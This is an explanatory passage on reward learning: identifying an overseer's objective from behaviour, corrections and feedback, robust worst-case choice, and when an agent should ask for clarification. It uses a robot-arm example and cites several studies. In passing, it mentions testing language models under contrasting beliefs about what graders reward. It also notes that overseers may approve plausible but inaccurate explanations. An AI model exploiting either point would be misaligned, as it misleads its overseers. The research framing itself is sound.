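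This identifies the two differences that matter for the swap but not the whole reward function. For example, adding 5 to the rewards for both b and c changes no choice in either arrangement. To satisfy the full condition, the two environments must connect the states differently enough to rule out every such change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether the equations from the two environments leave only a shared constant undetermined.

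A small difference between environments may satisfy the condition and still be of little use. Suppose the task changes so that each action leads to the other's destination 5% of the time, rather than every time as in a full swap. The two leads then differ by only 0.09d. An error of 0.1 in measuring that difference produces an error of 1.1 in d, compared with 0.06 after a full swap. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their theorem in general, since estimating a policy from data always introduces some error.

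Different discount factors can also separate immediate from future rewards. A deadline can do the same if the reward for each action stays the same over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth. With many steps left, an overseer may accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, but near the deadline there is too little time left to receive the later reward. Cao and colleagues prove that watching how choices change as the deadline approaches can identify the reward within a single environment, if the overseer can reach every state and the possible paths are varied enough.

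### Combining different kinds of evidence

Combining two sources of data can also reduce ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues call two sources incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of objectives that the other cannot. They prove that combining such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

Suppose the overseer's corrections widen the arm's clearance from the laptop but never move the arm from one side to the other. If the overseer also compares one left-hand route with one right-hand route often enough, a learner with a reliable model of the overseer's noise can estimate the gap in value between the sides and then compare any two routes. The left–right comparison alone would be of little use, since it covers only two routes.

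More types of data don't help if they all leave the same ambiguity. When every task starts from the same place, noisy choices of actions and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories both leave potential shaping undetermined, so a learner with both still can't determine it. Skalse and colleagues find that most standard sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several. The same reasoning supports moving the laptop as well as pushing the arm, and testing language models under contrasting beliefs about what their graders reward.

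### Asking people to check the inference

A learner can also show people what it has inferred. Suppose that after a push, the arm displays two statements, "you want the cup away from the laptop" and "you want it away from the edge", and the overseer deletes the second. The deletion gives the arm information that it could not get from any number of identical pushes.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this idea on moral dilemmas and films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as "privacy" for dilemmas and "emotional depth" for films. Each option was represented as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers matched each name to a direction in that vector space. Participants made 20 choices. Some groups saw three inferences after each choice and could either affirm or remove each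 one, or move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

The table shows the change in how accurately the learner predicted choices it had not trained on, in percentage points.

| What the researchers added | Compared with | Dilemmas (450 people) | Films (449 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | Ten random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirming or removing inferences | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
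| Rating inferences on five levels | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The feedback helped most after only a few choices, when the choices alone left the most room for doubt. The benefit of the named dimensions is harder to interpret, because a standard statistical method predicted film choices about as well without any names. That method finds the directions in which the options vary most. The names are still useful because they let people read the inference and edit it.

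People's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who affirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes, even though the model behind them predicted their choices no better. An overseer might likewise approve an explanation of a push that sounds sensible but isn't the real reason for it. The study also tested predictions only on more choices of the same kind, so it can't show whether edited inferences would help where the remaining objectives favor different actions, such as at a rearranged table.

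### Choosing when several objectives remain

An agent still has to choose a route when it can get no more evidence about the objective. Suppose the laptop is now in the middle of the table, and the agent considers only two objectives, keeping away from the laptop and keeping away from the edge. The table below shows how much worse each route is than the best route under each objective.

| Route | Loss if the laptop matters | Loss if the edge matters | Worst loss |
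|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Over the laptop | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Between the laptop and the edge | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most learning algorithms pick one objective that fits the data and follow it, which here risks a loss of 10. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend minimising the worst loss across all the objectives that fit. The arm would then pass between the laptop and the edge, a route that is optimal under neither objective.

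The best reward function to use may therefore be one that the learner knows is wrong. An earlier version of the work, Lazzati and Metelli's *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), gives the example of someone who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always drive fast, or may speed only when late. For a day when there is no rush, the first explanation predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50, so relying on either could produce an error of 50. The safest guess is 75, which can be wrong by at most 25. No reward function in the identified set predicts 75, so the best one for this purpose lies outside it.

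This does not mean that the driver will ever drive at 75. The compromise suits one question and one measure of error, and a different question may need a different compromise. It matches neither candidate here because there are only two, with nothing in between. When corrections only impose linear inequalities on feature weights, the average of two sets of weights that fit also fits, so it stays inside the identified set.

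Lazzati and Metelli also use the smallest achievable worst-case loss to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In their simulation, a learner has six pieces of feedback and must estimate how much a person prefers one policy to another. The feedback allows any value from −0.62 to 1.02, and the true value is 0.39. The midpoint, 0.2, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64. If an error of up to 0.82 is too large for the purpose, the learner needs more feedback. The ICLR 2026 version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, keeps this approach and extends the simulations.

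For estimates like these, where the loss behaves like a distance, robust choice can at best halve the worst error. It can help far more when the learner has to choose a policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour and gives no reason to prefer one action to another, so a learner that selected it could do anything. To limit its worst loss in the same task, the learner could instead repeat what an expert did.

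### The limits of caution

Worst-case reasoning requires a limit on how large rewards can be. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without one, the worst loss can be infinite for every policy, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing. The scale of the rewards matters even when they are bounded. Multiplying the edge objective by 100 changes neither its best route nor the corrections of an overseer who always picks the better option, but it raises the loss for travelling along the edge from 10 to 1,000. The cautious arm would then move toward the middle and over the laptop. The choice of normalisation therefore affects the compromise between objectives, even though it doesn't affect the best route under each one.

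The agent's choice also depends on whether it compares losses or scores. Suppose route P scores 1 under both remaining objectives, while Q scores 0 under one and 10 under the other. An agent that maximises its worst score picks P, while one that minimises its worst loss picks Q, because Q is at most 1 worse than P and could be 9 better. In the experiments of *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies that minimised the worst loss did much better under the true reward than policies that maximised the worst score.

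Sometimes the cautious policy is to choose at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which the best worst-case policy takes each of two actions half the time. If the arm had no route between the laptop and the edge, tossing a coin to choose its route would reduce its worst-case average loss from 10 to 5. But it could still lose 10 on any single trip, so the lower average would be little help to someone with only one laptop.

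### When another question is worth its cost

In the cup example, even the best compromise loses 3 on every trip, and an answer from the overseer would remove that loss. If the agent thinks both objectives are equally likely, it should ask as long as asking causes a loss of less than 3. If it is 90% sure that the laptop matters, travelling along the edge has an expected loss of only 1, so asking can reduce the expected loss by at most 1. An unreliable answer also helps less. If the odds are equal before asking and the answer is right 80% of the time, the agent's expected loss after hearing it is 2, so the answer reduces the expected loss by 1 rather than 3.

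*Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly proposes that people ask for clarification when the best action available to them risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve if they knew everything relevant. Uncertainty alone does not justify asking. The arm may be very unsure how much the overseer values a short path, but if every plausible value leads to the same route, asking would only waste the overseer's time.

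*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant after it acted, REVOIR calculated that asking first was not always efficient.

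The arm's choice depends on how often it will use the answer and whether a mistake can be undone. If it will cross the table 20 times, the compromise route carries a total penalty of 60, so asking a question with a penalty of 10 is easily worthwhile. If the overseer can redirect the arm before it reaches the laptop, at a penalty of 1, the arm can start moving and rely on the overseer to push it if needed. This works only if the overseer notices in time, because a push can't undo a coffee spill on the keyboard.
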